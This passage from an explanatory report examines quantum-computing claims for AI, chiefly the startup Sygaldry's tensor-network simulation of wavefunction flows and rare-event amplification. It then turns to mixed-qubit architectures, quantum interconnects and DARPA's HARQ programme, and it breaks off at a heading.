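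Gains of this sort are hard to interpret because a new block can help simply by adding parameters, and results vary from run to run. In *Quantum Circuits in Diffusion Models* (July 2026), Kim and Yoo designed a study to separate these effects. They added a small module to image generators with about 23 million parameters. The module adjusts the strength of the model's internal signals, and at its centre they placed a simulated 8-qubit circuit, a small classical network or nothing. They kept everything else the same, including the starting state and the training schedule.

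They scored 1,000 generated images at a time with the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower scores are better. The table shows average scores over five sampling runs for a standard diffusion model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Centre of the module | Parameters | Digits | Photographs |
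|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 14.79 ± 0.77 | 55.14 ± 0.57 |
| Quantum | 16 | 14.80 ± 0.74 | 54.96 ± 0.92 |
| Classical | 16 | 15.18 ± 0.89 | 55.30 ± 0.45 |
| Quantum | 32 | 14.52 ± 0.70 | 54.74 ± 0.60 |
| Classical | 32 | 14.67 ± 0.72 | 54.80 ± 0.23 |
| Classical | 144 | 14.59 ± 0.86 | 54.85 ± 0.45 |

The quantum circuits scored slightly better than classical networks of the same size, but by less than the normal variation between runs. They needed only between a ninth and a quarter as many parameters as the 144-parameter classical network, but the 32-parameter classical network did as well as the larger one, which was therefore bigger than it needed to be. When Kim and Yoo retrained the 32-parameter quantum and 144-parameter classical versions from five different starting points, neither consistently scored better. Results were similar for latent diffusion models, which generate images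 in a compressed form.

In a third type of generator, the quantum circuits did clearly worse, scoring about 24.5 against 19.1 for the classical network. Kim and Yoo traced this to the circuit's use of its inputs as rotation angles, which repeat every 2π radians. The inputs in this model were typically around 1,000 radians, so they wrapped round more than a hundred times and the circuit's output barely responded to them. Limiting the angles to one turn largely fixed the problem. One of the quantum circuits then scored 16.25, slightly better than the classical network's 16.62, though in a single training run.

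The study has limited power to find a quantum benefit, because the module made little difference to the standard models whatever it contained, and a classical computer can easily simulate eight qubits. The study also doesn't show whether quantum hardware would be faster, since simulating the circuit took more computation than running the classical network. It does show how easily an unmatched comparison can produce an apparent quantum gain.

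*Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in larger circuits as a central unsolved problem. Circuits flexible enough to represent useful functions tend to have vanishingly small gradients, which makes them very hard to train, while those simple enough to train well can often be simulated on a classical computer. Success with a small trainable circuit is therefore weak evidence for the exponential speedup of training and inference that Sygaldry advertises.

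### Questions for any claim of exponential speedup

A reader faced with such a claim, from Sygaldry or anyone else, can ask:

- Which quantity makes the gap grow exponentially? It could be the length of a vector, the length of the text or the number of parameters, and the cost may rise steeply with something else, such as the number of layers.
- What exactly comes out at the end? One sample or one average is cheap to read, and a full set of trained weights is not.
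- Where are the data before the computation starts, and does the step count include loading them again for every run? If the method needs QRAM, how much energy and classical work does each query take?
- Has anyone measured the condition number, sparsity and scaling factors in real models, at several sizes? How accurate does the answer have to be?
- Which classical method is the comparison, and does it have the same access to the data and the same tolerance for error? Has anyone tried seriously to dequantize the algorithm?
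- How much of the whole job's running time does the faster step account for, and at what problem size does the quantum version actually finish first?

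## Testing a quantum method for sampling from AI models

Outsiders can examine some of these questions using a technical paper from Sygaldry itself. *Scalable quantum simulation of continuous-time generative models via tensor networks* (Kodama, Wray and colleagues, 2026) tested a quantum method for extracting statistics from image generators and similar models. All six authors work for Sygaldry, including Chad Rigetti and Michael Keiser. They released the paper in August 2026 with their code and data, so others can check it. It appears to be the only technical work Sygaldry has published, which is unsurprising for a company with about 30 employees (Built In, *Sygaldry*).

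The method offers at best a quadratic speedup over ordinary sampling. Kodama and colleagues tested it in simulations on classical computers, and the paper's most striking figures come from comparing one classical simulation with another.

### From noise to data

The method applies to diffusion models and the closely related flow models. Developers use both for pictures and protein structures. Most chatbots instead choose one token at a time, although some researchers are trying diffusion and flow methods on text.

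In a flow model, a picture or a molecule is a point x in a space with d dimensions, one for each number in its description. A neural network assigns every point a velocity vₜ(x) at each time t from 0 to 1. To generate something, the computer draws a starting point from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and follows the velocities:

dx/dt = vₜ(x)

Suppose the training data are single numbers in two clusters, around −3 and +3. The velocities move starting points on the right towards +3 and those on the left towards −3, so the single hump of noise splits in two.

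The most popular way to train such a network is flow matching. The computer picks a random noise point x₀ and a random training example x₁, then takes a point on the straight line between them, (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁. A point that moves along this line at constant speed as the time t goes from 0 to 1 has velocity x₁ − x₀, and the network has to predict this velocity from the position and time alone. Because many lines pass close to any given point, the network learns their average velocity. Moving noise points at that average velocity turns the noise distribution into the data distribution.

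Engineers train diffusion models differently from flow models, but they can convert a trained diffusion model into a flow with the same distribution at every moment. A quantum method for flows therefore applies to both.

One run of the model gives one sample, which is enough for someone who wants a picture, but a chemist who wants the average of some property across the molecules a model generates must run it many times. The error of an average over m samples shrinks as 1/√m, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples. The quantum method would reduce the computation needed to estimate such averages.

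### Turning a flow into a quantum state

The method comes from a team at IBM Research and several academic institutes. Layden, Sweke and colleagues (2025), in *Wavefunction Flows*, showed how to turn a trained flow model into a quantum computation that ends in the state

|Ψ⟩ = Σ √p(x) |x⟩

where the sum runs over a grid of points x and p(x) is the probability that the model generates x. A measurement therefore draws x with probability p(x). Physicists call a state of this kind a qsample.

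The derivation starts from the fact that a flow only moves probability around. The density p at a point falls if more flows out than in, which the continuity equation expresses as

∂p/∂t = −∇·(vp)

Layden and colleagues took the square root, Ψ = √p, and asked what equation it obeys. If the velocity is the slope of some potential V, so that v = ∇V, the answer is the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of motion for quantum systems:

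i ∂Ψ/∂t = HΨ, with H = i(KV − VK)

Here K is the usual operator for kinetic energy, −½∇², and V multiplies the state by the potential at each point. H, the Hamiltonian, determines how the state changes. This one may not occur in nature, but a quantum computer can simulate it. The procedure is:

1. Train the flow model on a classical computer in the normal way, which gives V.
2. Prepare the qsample of the Gaussian noise. This is easy because each dimension has its own register of qubits and its own bell curve.
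3. Divide the time from 0 to 1 into short steps. In each step, apply four operations based on K and four based on V, in alternation.
4. Measure the final state, or pass it to another quantum algorithm.

The method doesn't need to load a large dataset, so it avoids one of the main bottlenecks of quantum linear algebra. But the trained network has to become part of the circuit. For each V operation, the computer runs the network to write V(x) into spare qubits, rotates the phase of each amplitude accordingly, then runs the network backwards to clear the spare qubits. That makes eight runs per time step. With 160 steps, the number Kodama and colleagues used in their largest tests, preparing the state once would take 1,280 runs, whereas image generators often produce a picture in a few dozen runs.

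The number of qubits is a smaller problem in low dimensions. A grid with 32 points along each dimension needs five logical qubits per dimension, or 40 for eight dimensions, plus the spare ones. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers and would need 15,360 qubits. Layden and colleagues proved that, for smooth distributions and a fixed accuracy, the number of time steps needed grows no faster than about d⁶, where d is the number of dimensions. For the small photograph, d⁶ is about 8 × 10²⁰. This upper limit leaves out the constants, and the true requirement may be far lower, but a practical method for pictures would need a much better guarantee or good experimental evidence.

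Measuring the qsample gives one ordinary sample, which the classical model could have produced. Wavefunction flows give no advantage to a user who wants a single picture, so they would not deliver the faster image generation that Sygaldry promised at its launch.

The advantage comes from processing the qsample further before measuring it. When estimating the average of a quantity with standard deviation σ, the best classical method has an error of about σ/√m after m samples. A quantum algorithm can reach an error of about σ/m with roughly m uses of the preparation circuit, ignoring logarithmic factors. An estimate accurate to a thousandth of σ takes on the order of a million classical samples or a thousand uses of the circuit. Layden and colleagues suggest applications such as estimating how strongly molecules bind or reconstructing a signal from incomplete measurements.

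They also point out limits. The grid and the finite time steps introduce errors that more repetitions don't remove. For a given circuit, the advantage therefore disappears once the user wants more accuracy than the circuit can provide. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more qubits and more steps. Their proof compares the quantum algorithm with plain averaging, but classical statisticians also have specialised methods, such as sequential Monte Carlo, which steers a population of samples towards the cases of interest.

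### Compressing the state with a tensor network

Wavefunction flows existed only as mathematics until Sygaldry's paper. A direct classical simulation has to store an amplitude for every grid point. A grid with 32 points along each of eight dimensions would need 32⁸, or about 1.1 trillion, amplitudes, which would take up nearly 18 terabytes.

Kodama and colleagues compressed the state with a tensor network, which exploits regularities in the amplitudes. In two dimensions, the amplitudes form a 32 × 32 table with 1,024 entries. If every entry equals a number for its row times a number for its column, 64 numbers are enough to rebuild the table. If the table is a sum of D such products, it takes 64D numbers, which is still far fewer than 1,024 when D is small.

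A matrix product state, the type of tensor network in the paper, extends this to more dimensions. Each dimension gets a set of small matrices, one for each of its 32 grid positions. To find the amplitude at a point, the program picks the matching matrix from each set and multiplies them in order. The width D of the matrices is called the bond dimension, and a larger D allows the coordinates to depend on one another in more complicated ways. For d dimensions with N grid points each, memory grows as d·N·D² instead of Nᵈ. With eight dimensions and D = 32, the matrices contain about 199,000 numbers instead of 1.1 trillion.

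The simulation then runs as follows:

1. It starts with the Gaussian state, for which D = 1 because the amplitude is a product of one curve per dimension.
2. It applies the K operations to each dimension separately, using Fourier transforms. The matrices stay the same size.
3. For the V operations, it first builds a compressed copy of V. An interpolation routine evaluates V at a small number of well-chosen grid points and fills in the rest.
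4. It adjusts the matrices one dimension at a time, so that they follow the true evolution as closely as their size allows. A slower variant adjusts two dimensions together and lets D grow when necessary.
5. After the last time step, it draws samples directly from the matrices.

The most important design choice is in step 3, where the V operation multiplies each amplitude by e^(iβV), with β a constant set by the step size. This function can oscillate too rapidly to compress well. V itself is smooth, so the team compressed V and never built the oscillating function for the whole grid.

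### What the simulations showed

The team first checked the theory in two dimensions without compression. The errors from the grid and the time steps shrank at almost exactly the predicted rates. In a simulation, the quantum evolution reproduced a spiral-shaped distribution called the "Swiss roll".

Most of the other tests used Gaussian mixtures with two clusters on each axis, for a total of 2d clusters. Kodama and colleagues scored the results with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of samples along 128 random directions and averages the differences. Lower scores are better, but even two sets of 500 samples from the true distribution score above zero because they differ by chance. The table shows this baseline score alongside each method's best average score.

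| Dimensions | Two true sets | Classical flow sampler | Full-grid simulation | Tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.131 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.143 | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.102 | 0.104 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.106 | – | 0.093 |
| 7 | 0.062 | 0.101 | – | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.094 | – | 0.100 |

Compression evidently did little harm. The tensor network also appears slightly better than the classical sampler in every case but the last, though each score is the best from a search over many settings, with at most three runs per setting. The team repeated part of the comparison with ten runs and a trained V instead of the exact formula. Their supplementary table shows that the classical sampler then did better in every dimension listed, from two to five, scoring 0.077 against 0.156 in five dimensions. However, in the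 main text they describe this check as confirming the original ordering.

The full-grid simulation took about 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) in five dimensions and needed too much memory to run in six. In eight dimensions, the tensor network used about 10 million times less memory than a full grid would, and at least 1,000 times less time. The team extrapolated the grid's eight-dimensional running time from its results in three, four and five dimensions.

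Both ratios compare programs that simulate the same quantum algorithm on ordinary processors, so neither is a quantum speedup or a comparison with a GPU. The slower program stores every point of the grid, which sampling from a flow model doesn't require. The usual classical method follows a single moving point per sample, and in the team's own comparisons for three to five dimensions, it was among the methods with the best balance of accuracy and computation.

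For larger problems, Kodama and colleagues trained V directly as a matrix product state, so they no longer needed the interpolation. This version reached 32 dimensions, where a full grid with 32 points per dimension would have about 10⁴⁸ amplitudes, while the trained V had about 64,000 parameters. In 32 dimensions, the simulated quantum evolution scored 0.031, compared with 0.025 for an ordinary classical flow with the same V.

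These mixtures are easy to compress because each cluster is a product of one-dimensional bell curves. A matrix product state can therefore represent 2d clusters exactly with a bond dimension of at most 2d. This argument applies to the probabilities, not strictly to their square roots or to V, but those also compressed well in practice. Kodama and colleagues note that clusters with correlated coordinates need a much larger bond dimension. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and none of the tests used pictures, molecules or text.

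### Amplifying rare events

The paper's one application is finding rare samples, defined as those more than four standard deviations (4σ) from the centre of their nearest cluster. About 1 sample in 16,000 is that far out in one dimension, but the share rises to 4.24 per cent in eight dimensions because the deviations along all the axes combine. Rejection sampling, the simple classical method, generates samples and discards the common ones, so it needs about 23.6 samples (1/0.0424) for each rare one.

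Amplitude amplification does better by increasing the rare part of the quantum state before measuring it. If p is the probability of a rare result, the state is

|Ψ⟩ = sin θ |rare⟩ + cos θ |common⟩, with sin²θ = p

This is an arrow in a plane, at an angle θ above the "common" axis. Each round of amplification consists of two reflections. The first flips the sign of the rare part, which moves the arrow from θ to −θ. The second reflects it across its original direction, which takes it from −θ to 3θ. Every round therefore adds 2θ to the angle, and after n rounds the probability of measuring a rare sample is

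P(n) = sin²((2n + 1)θ)

To carry out the second reflection, the computer undoes the state preparation and repeats it. One attempt with n rounds thus takes 2n + 1 preparations, counting each reversal as one. If the attempt fails, the computer starts again, so the average number of preparations per rare sample is (2n + 1)/P(n). For p = 4.24 per cent, θ is about 0.207 radians, which gives:

| Rounds n | Preparations per attempt | Chance of a rare sample | Preparations per rare sample |
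|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.2% | 23.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 34% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 74% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 99% | 7.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 92% | 9.8 |

Three rounds give the highest chance of success, and by the fourth the arrow has turned past the "rare" axis. But two rounds need fewer preparations per rare sample on average, because repeating the process after occasional failures adds fewer preparations than a third round would. Kodama and colleagues chose the number of rounds that minimized this average in each case. When p is small, this gives a quadratic speedup, with about 1.38/√p preparations per rare sample compared with 1/p for rejection.

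They reported that 500 preparations would yield 104 rare samples with amplification and 42 with rejection, a ratio of 2.5. For a 4.24 per cent tail, the formulas give only about 74 and 21. The 42 samples are 8.4 per cent of 500, almost twice the target's share. According to the Methods section, the numbers differ because the team used the share of rare samples measured in its simulated distributions, whereas 4.24 per cent is the theoretical value for a perfect mixture. The 104 samples from amplification imply a similar share, about 8.9 per cent, in the simulated quantum state. At that share, one round of amplification works best and takes about 4.8 preparations per rare sample.

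Both simulations therefore put about twice as much probability beyond 4σ as they should. The paper doesn't explain why. Errors in V are a likely cause, because the classical and quantum versions used the same trained V and have similar excesses. The error in shape could be small, since in eight dimensions, clusters only 7 per cent too wide would double the probability beyond 4σ.

Farther into the tails, the discrepancy seems much worse. The table compares the reported savings with those the formulas would give if both distributions had the correct tails. The last column shows the shares that the reported results imply, assuming the classical and quantum tails remain similar at 5σ and 6σ.

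| Distance from centre | True share of samples | Expected saving | Reported saving | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 4.24% | 3.5 times | 2.5 times | 8.4–8.9% |
| 5σ | 0.16% | 18 times | 5.9 times | about 1.5% |
| 6σ | 0.002% | 170 times | 7.8 times | about 0.9% |

If that assumption holds, errors in the simulations produced nearly all the samples beyond 6σ. The team presents the tails as evidence that rare events survive compression, but using them to estimate the probability of a rare failure would give an answer hundreds of times too high. Amplification would find these false rare events efficiently, because it works on whatever state the circuit prepares.

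Kodama and colleagues did not run an amplification circuit, even in simulation. They calculated the success rates from the sin² formula, then fitted the resulting amount of computation and got a constant of 1.383, where theory predicts 1.380. This confirms that they did the calculation consistently, but it isn't independent evidence for the speedup because the fitted values came from the theory.

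Amplification also requires a circuit that recognises rare samples. For these mixtures, the circuit would compare distances from the cluster centres, which the team estimates would take on the order of d² arithmetic operations. But because the rule is so simple, a classical program could generate points in the tails directly and skip the rejection step.

### From a quadratic to an exponential speedup

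Sygaldry promises to speed up training and inference exponentially, but the method in its paper starts after training, and its advantage is quadratic. That could still help a lot with very rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a million, amplification takes about 1,400 quantum preparations instead of a million classical samples, so it saves time if each preparation takes less than about 700 times as long as a classical sample. For an event with a probability of 4.24 per cent, the preparation must take less than 3.5 times as long.

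Nobody yet knows how long a preparation would take, because Kodama and colleagues neither compiled a circuit nor estimated the hardware it would need. Their formula gives an upper limit on the number of gates. For their mixtures, this limit grows as d⁹ on a fixed grid, assuming that the bond dimension of V grows in proportion to d. Going from 8 dimensions to 32 would then multiply the limit by about 260,000. Like the d⁶ limit on time steps, it may be far higher than what real circuits need.

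The paper describes its test cases as "squarely in the dequantizable regime", meaning that classical algorithms can match the quantum one there. If the state, the potential V and the rule for recognising a rare sample all have low bond dimensions, a classical tensor network can calculate the probability of a rare event directly, without sampling. This makes a useful case harder to find, because a low bond dimension for V also keeps the team's estimate of the quantum circuit's size under control.

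Tensor networks are also improving. According to the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions* (2026), physicists at its Flatiron Institute adapted a 1980s algorithm and used tensor networks to tackle a class of quantum physics problems on a conventional computer. Other researchers had claimed that only quantum computers could solve these problems.

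Kodama and colleagues think a quantum advantage is more plausible when the rule is easy to run as a circuit but hard to compress. Their example is a separate program that accepts or rejects each output of a generative model. If the program accepted one output in a million, amplification could find acceptable outputs with far fewer runs of the model. But the program would have to run inside the quantum circuit on every round, and the team has not yet tried such an example.

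## Building a quantum computer from several types of qubit

Even the quadratic speedup in Sygaldry's sampling paper requires circuits far longer than a machine without error correction can run. Sygaldry plans to run its algorithms on a fault-tolerant machine that combines several types of qubit. No single type is fast, long-lived and easy to build in large numbers, so combining them could reduce the number of qubits or the time needed. But the parts would have to exchange quantum states quickly and accurately, and the best links between separate processors are still much too slow.

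### Four types of qubit

A superconducting qubit is a small electrical circuit on a chip. Engineers cool it to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and control it with microwaves. Neutral-atom and trapped-ion computers use single atoms in a vacuum as qubits. Focused laser beams hold the neutral atoms, and electric fields hold the ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A photonic qubit is a particle of light travelling through a chip or fibre.

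| | Superconducting circuits | Neutral atoms | Trapped ions | Photons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-qubit gate time | 10–100 ns | 0.1–1 µs, plus 0.1–1 ms to move atoms | Tens to hundreds of µs | No direct gate; joint measurements that sometimes fail |
| Error per two-qubit gate | About 0.1% | Below 0.5% | About 0.1% or less | Mainly loss of the photon |
| Coherence time (how long a state lasts) | Tens to hundreds of µs | About 10 s | About 10 s or more | Until lost; about 4.5% disappear per km of telecom fibre |
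| One round of error checking | About 1 µs | About 1 ms | About 1 ms | No comparable figure |
| Connectivity | Fixed, mostly neighbours | Any pair, by moving atoms | Any pair within a module | Any pair, through switches and fibre |
| Large demonstrated system | 1,121 qubits | About 10,000 atoms | 98 ions | No comparable count |

The gate times for superconducting circuits and neutral atoms come from *Bridging Superconducting and Neutral-Atom Platforms for Efficient Fault-Tolerant Quantum Architectures* (Fang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). The count of 10,000 atoms comes from *Building superconducting and neutral atom quantum computers* (Neven, 2026). Several other entries are typical values for good machines rather than records.

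Menssen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* that the biggest atom arrays and the most accurate atomic gates usually come from separate experiments. The largest systems are therefore not necessarily the best computers. Superconducting chips need more wiring for nearly every added qubit. IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor used about a mile of wiring inside one refrigerator, according to *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (Mundada, Khindanov and colleagues, 2026), a design study from the quantum software company Q-CTRL.

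### Logical qubits in 2026

Larger error-correcting codes can now make qubits more reliable. In 2024 Google built a logical qubit from 101 superconducting qubits. Each increase in code size roughly halved the error rate, which reached about 1 in 700 per round of checking. If that trend continued, reaching one error in a billion rounds would take about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. Menssen and colleagues report that neutral-atom researchers have since carried out their first below-threshold error correction.

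Trapped ions allow much denser codes. *Remote Entanglement in Lattice Surgery* (2026) describes one that fits 48 logical qubits into 80 physical ones. Its distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information and escape detection, is 4. A code of distance d is guaranteed to correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, which is only one error for this code. A count of logical qubits is therefore of little use without their error rate.

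Menssen and colleagues estimate that useful computations need roughly 100,000 to a million physical qubits. The largest neutral-atom systems have grown by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and gate errors have fallen by about 40% a year. At that growth rate, arrays would go from 10,000 atoms to 100,000 in about four years, but the lasers and electronics would also have to control every atom accurately.

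### Dividing the work

Mundada and colleagues note that in one leading method for factoring large numbers, the average logical qubit sits idle for 96 to 97 per cent of the time. Keeping idle qubits in a fast superconducting processor wastes expensive hardware, so they propose mixing qubit types, with a small processor for gates and a large, slower memory of atoms or of rare-earth ions in crystals. A "quantum bus", usually made of optical links, connects the two.

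They add separate factories for magic states. Most error-correcting codes make one group of gates, the Clifford gates, fairly easy to apply. A classical computer can efficiently simulate a circuit that contains only Clifford gates, so a useful quantum algorithm needs at least one other kind, typically the T gate. To apply a T gate, the machine uses up a magic state, which is a specially prepared logical qubit. Making one reliably takes many attempts, and often more time than the rest of the computation.

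Each module can also use the code that suits it. Superconducting qubits mostly interact with their neighbours, which is enough for the surface code. Atoms can move, so they can use denser codes with long-range connections. One such code in Fang and colleagues' design holds 12 logical qubits at distance 18 in 576 atoms, and another 158 atoms load and unload the data. The surface code would need about 7,800 atoms for 12 logical qubits at that distance, more than ten times as many.

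A superconducting processor completes about 1,000 rounds of error checking in the time an atomic memory completes one. If the processor has to wait for data, it keeps correcting errors, and every round adds a small risk of failure. The classical decoders have to process new results from the processor every microsecond and match them with the memory's slower results whenever the two exchange data. In Q-CTRL's design, a compiler (software that turns an algorithm into machine instructions) reorders operations to avoid transfers. The design also stretches the memory's cycle to a whole number of processor cycles.

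### Moving a state between modules

To move a quantum state, the modules first share a Bell pair, two entangled qubits with one in each module. The sending module measures its data qubit together with its half of the pair and sends the result, two ordinary bits, to the other module. Depending on their values, the receiving module applies up to two simple gates to its own half, which then holds the original state. This process, called teleportation, uses up the pair and destroys the state at the sending end, so it makes no copy.

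In a typical optical link, a qubit in each module emits a photon that is entangled with it. The two photons meet at a beam splitter, and a particular pattern of detector clicks shows that the two qubits are now entangled. If a photon goes missing, the modules repeat the process. Lost photons slow the link but do little harm to the entangled pairs produced by successful attempts.

Linking logical qubits in different modules takes many entangled pairs. What Mundada and colleagues call transversal teleportation moves each physical data qubit separately, which takes d² pairs for a surface code of distance d. Lattice surgery joins the two codes along an edge and takes d pairs by their count, but the joined codes need d rounds of error checking at the slower module's speed.

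### How the link limits the machine

If d is 15, one logical transfer takes 225 pairs by transversal teleportation or 15 by lattice surgery. The table shows how long a link would take to make them.

| Link | Pairs per second | 15 pairs | 225 pairs | Processor rounds during 225 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped-ion record | 250 | 60 ms | 0.9 s | 900,000 |
| Neutral atoms with optical cavities (predicted) | 100,000 | 0.15 ms | 2.25 ms | 2,250 |
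| US government research target | 10 million | 1.5 µs | 22.5 µs | 22.5 |

A program with a million transversal transfers in sequence would spend more than ten days on communication at the ion record and 22.5 seconds at the target rate. A faster processor would not shorten either delay. With lattice surgery, speeding up the link soon stops helping because the memory's clock becomes the limit. Its 15 rounds at a millisecond each take 15 ms regardless of the link's speed.

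Fidelity, which measures how closely a real pair matches a perfect one, also matters. The 250-a-second experiment reached 94 per cent. If the other 6 per cent is treated as errors, a batch of 225 pairs would contain about 13 faulty ones, but a distance-15 code is certain to correct only seven. It can often correct more, but it also has to correct the processor's own errors. At 99.9 per cent fidelity, most batches would contain no faulty pairs.

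The machine can distil pairs, using up several noisy ones to make a better one. If each good pair took ten raw ones, every time in the table would be ten times longer. Lattice surgery tolerates more noise, because the noisy pairs affect only the edge where the codes meet. *Remote Entanglement in Lattice Surgery* indicates that the best ion fidelity, 97.0 per cent in a separate and slower experiment, is good enough to use without distillation. Speed is the bigger problem, because even with a lenient error target, 250 pairs a second is about 100 times too slow to keep up with the program.

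One remedy is to store entangled pairs in advance, if they last long enough. *A Cavity-Interfaced Register of Trapped-Ion Qubits with Multi-Second Coherence* (2026) estimates from measurements on four memory ions that, on average, the link could make about four new pairs before the first stored pair lost its entanglement, and 43 before the last one did.

A memory inside the link can also help. Normally both photons have to arrive in the same attempt, so if each arrives 1 per cent of the time, only 1 attempt in 10,000 can succeed. An atom that stores the first photon's state until the second arrives removes that requirement. In the model from *Single-atom-based asynchronous photonic interconnect for scalable modular quantum computing* (2026), the link needs 3.2 million attempts a second to reach one target rate with the memory, and about 190 million without it.

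Other researchers expect to do without such a memory. *Remote entanglement need not be the bottleneck for modular trapped-ion quantum computing* (2026) proposes using many optical channels side by side. Matching the 10-million target at the record rate per channel would take 40,000 channels, so each channel would also have to become faster. *Fast Quantum Interconnects via Neutral Atom Ensembles* (2026), the source of the table's prediction for cavities, proposes using clouds of atoms that interact more strongly with light. By its calculations, such a link could approach the speed of a two-qubit gate. Both designs are promising, but the measured rates are still far lower.

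### From microwaves to light

Joining superconducting qubits to atoms is even harder. Superconducting qubits exchange microwave photons at a few gigahertz, while light in a telecom fibre has a frequency of around 200,000 gigahertz, so each optical photon carries tens of thousands of times as much energy. At room temperature, a 5-gigahertz channel contains about 1,250 stray thermal photons, enough to swamp a single-photon signal, while an optical fibre contains almost none. The link must therefore convert each microwave photon to light before it leaves the cold hardware, without measuring or copying its state.

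Aditto, Ifty and Zahin (2026) explain in *Toward Scalable Heterogeneous Quantum Networks* that direct conversion needs an efficiency above 50 per cent and far less than one added noise photon. Below 50 per cent, more of the signal leaks into the surroundings than reaches the receiver. If the receiver could still recover the state perfectly, someone collecting the leaked part could too, which would produce two copies of an unknown quantum state, and that is impossible.

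Microwaves and light interact only weakly in most materials, so engineers strengthen the interaction with a powerful laser. The laser also heats the device, which creates noise. One converter in Aditto and colleagues' review reached 47 per cent efficiency but added 38 noise photons. Reported efficiencies above 90 per cent are internal, which means they leave out losses as signals enter and leave the device.

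Links that make Bell pairs can tolerate low efficiency because failed attempts can be repeated, but they still need low noise. *Microwave-to-Optical Quantum Transduction of Photons for Quantum Interconnects* (2025) describes a device that converted the state of a superconducting qubit to light with 1.2 per cent efficiency and less than 0.12 added noise photons. If a link needed one converted photon from each end, at most about 1 attempt in 7,200 would succeed, before any other losses.

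Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal two-qubit control across dilution refrigerators via a 10-km coherent optical link*, connected two refrigerators with 10 km of fibre. They used the link to send control pulses for gates, not quantum states. The pulses entangled a superconducting qubit and a microwave cavity, both in the receiving refrigerator, with 80.6 per cent fidelity. Only about 1 microwave photon in 7 million became light in the fibre. That was enough for control pulses, which contain a great many photons, but a quantum state carried by a single photon would almost always be lost. The link could still help to coordinate separate modules.

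### What a mixed machine gains on paper

Fang and colleagues used 13 test programs to model two ways of combining superconducting circuits with neutral atoms. One uses atoms for the main computation and superconducting circuits to produce magic states. On average, it ran 752 times faster than a machine made only of atoms and used about 3 per cent more physical qubits. It was 1.32 times slower than a machine made only of superconducting qubits, but that machine needed nearly four times as many qubits as the all-atom one.

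A simplified calculation explains most of the speedup. The chosen method takes about 2,400 rounds to make a magic state, or 2.4 seconds with atoms and 2.4 milliseconds with superconducting qubits. An ordinary layer of gates on atoms takes 1 to 3 milliseconds. For a layer that takes 1 millisecond and needs one magic state, making the state with superconducting qubits instead of atoms cuts the total from about 2.4 seconds to 3.4 milliseconds, a factor of about 700.

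The comparison assumes one factory per machine, which puts the all-atom machine at a disadvantage. A factory needs 463 qubits, and atoms are relatively easy to add. With 100 factories, an all-atom machine would use about 46,000 more atoms and make a magic state every 24 milliseconds on average. The mixed machine, still with one factory, would then be about seven times faster in the same simplified calculation. Fang and colleagues note that a faster but larger type of factory would also reduce the mixed machine's advantage.

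The second design separates memory from processing. It stores idle logical qubits in dense codes on atoms, and one version does all the computing on superconducting qubits. This approach used up to 10.8 times fewer physical qubits than superconducting-only designs. Arithmetic and some physics simulations saved the most. Programs that involve many qubits in each operation saved less, and some needed more qubits than they would on superconducting-only designs. The 752-fold speedup came from a different design. A version that combines both ideas ran 237 times faster than its all-atom equivalent and typically used fewer than 10,000 physical qubits.

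The headline results assume that a magic state crosses the link in 10⁻⁷ seconds, roughly the time light takes to travel 20 metres through fibre. The first design is not very sensitive to this time, and its speedup is still 571-fold with a delay of a millisecond. But if the link were only as fast as the ion record, making the pairs for one distance-15 magic state would take 60 milliseconds with lattice surgery, and the speedup would fall to about 40 in the simplified calculation. With transversal teleportation, making the pairs would take 0.9 seconds and the speedup would fall to about 3. Fang and colleagues describe their model for moving stored data as "minimal, optimistic".

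Mundada and colleagues account for the pairs in more detail and still find that their design needs up to 138 times fewer physical qubits than a single-type surface-code machine to run the quantum Fourier transform, a building block of many algorithms. They estimate that the design could factor a 2,048-bit number, a size common in encryption, with 381,000 qubits in 9.2 days.

Neither study includes an AI workload. The arithmetic tests come closest to Sygaldry's sampling method, which has to run a neural network inside the quantum circuit. How much a separate memory could save would depend on whether such a circuit leaves most of its qubits idle, as factoring does.

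### DARPA's HARQ programme

DARPA, the US defence department's advanced research agency, is funding work on the same problems. It launched its Heterogeneous Architectures for Quantum (HARQ) programme on 14 April 2026, the day Sygaldry announced its funding. According to DARPA's *For quantum computing, different qubits are better together* (2026), 19 teams from 15 organisations will each work for 24 months on either software or links.

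The software teams have to write compilers that assign each part of a program to the most suitable qubits. They aim to cut the resources a program needs by a factor of 1,000 for circuits with at least 1,000 logical qubits. The hardware teams are developing parts for links that could transfer 10 million states a second with 99.9 per cent fidelity. DARPA concedes in its call for proposals, *Heterogeneous Architectures for Quantum (HARQ)* (2025), that standard teleportation methods and components offer no basis for reaching those figures. In *HARQ*, DARPA also calls the metrics "intentionally hard!" in reply to applicants who asked for easier targets for microwave-to-optical converters.

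DARPA pays up to $2 million per project in the first phase of its programme, which ends with working components. Tests of a complete link between different types of qubit would come later, if DARPA approves them. According to Executive Gov, Justin Cohen, the programme's manager, said the agency was paying for technology missing from corporate road maps. A company that promises a computer with several types of qubit has to develop that technology or get it from someone else.

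Sygaldry is not among the 15 organisations, which include Q-CTRL, IonQ, Infleqtion, Harvard and Stanford. The University of Michigan, one of Sygaldry's investors, is also on the list, on the software side. DARPA does not publish who applied, so little can be inferred about Sygaldry's technology from its absence.

### One type or two

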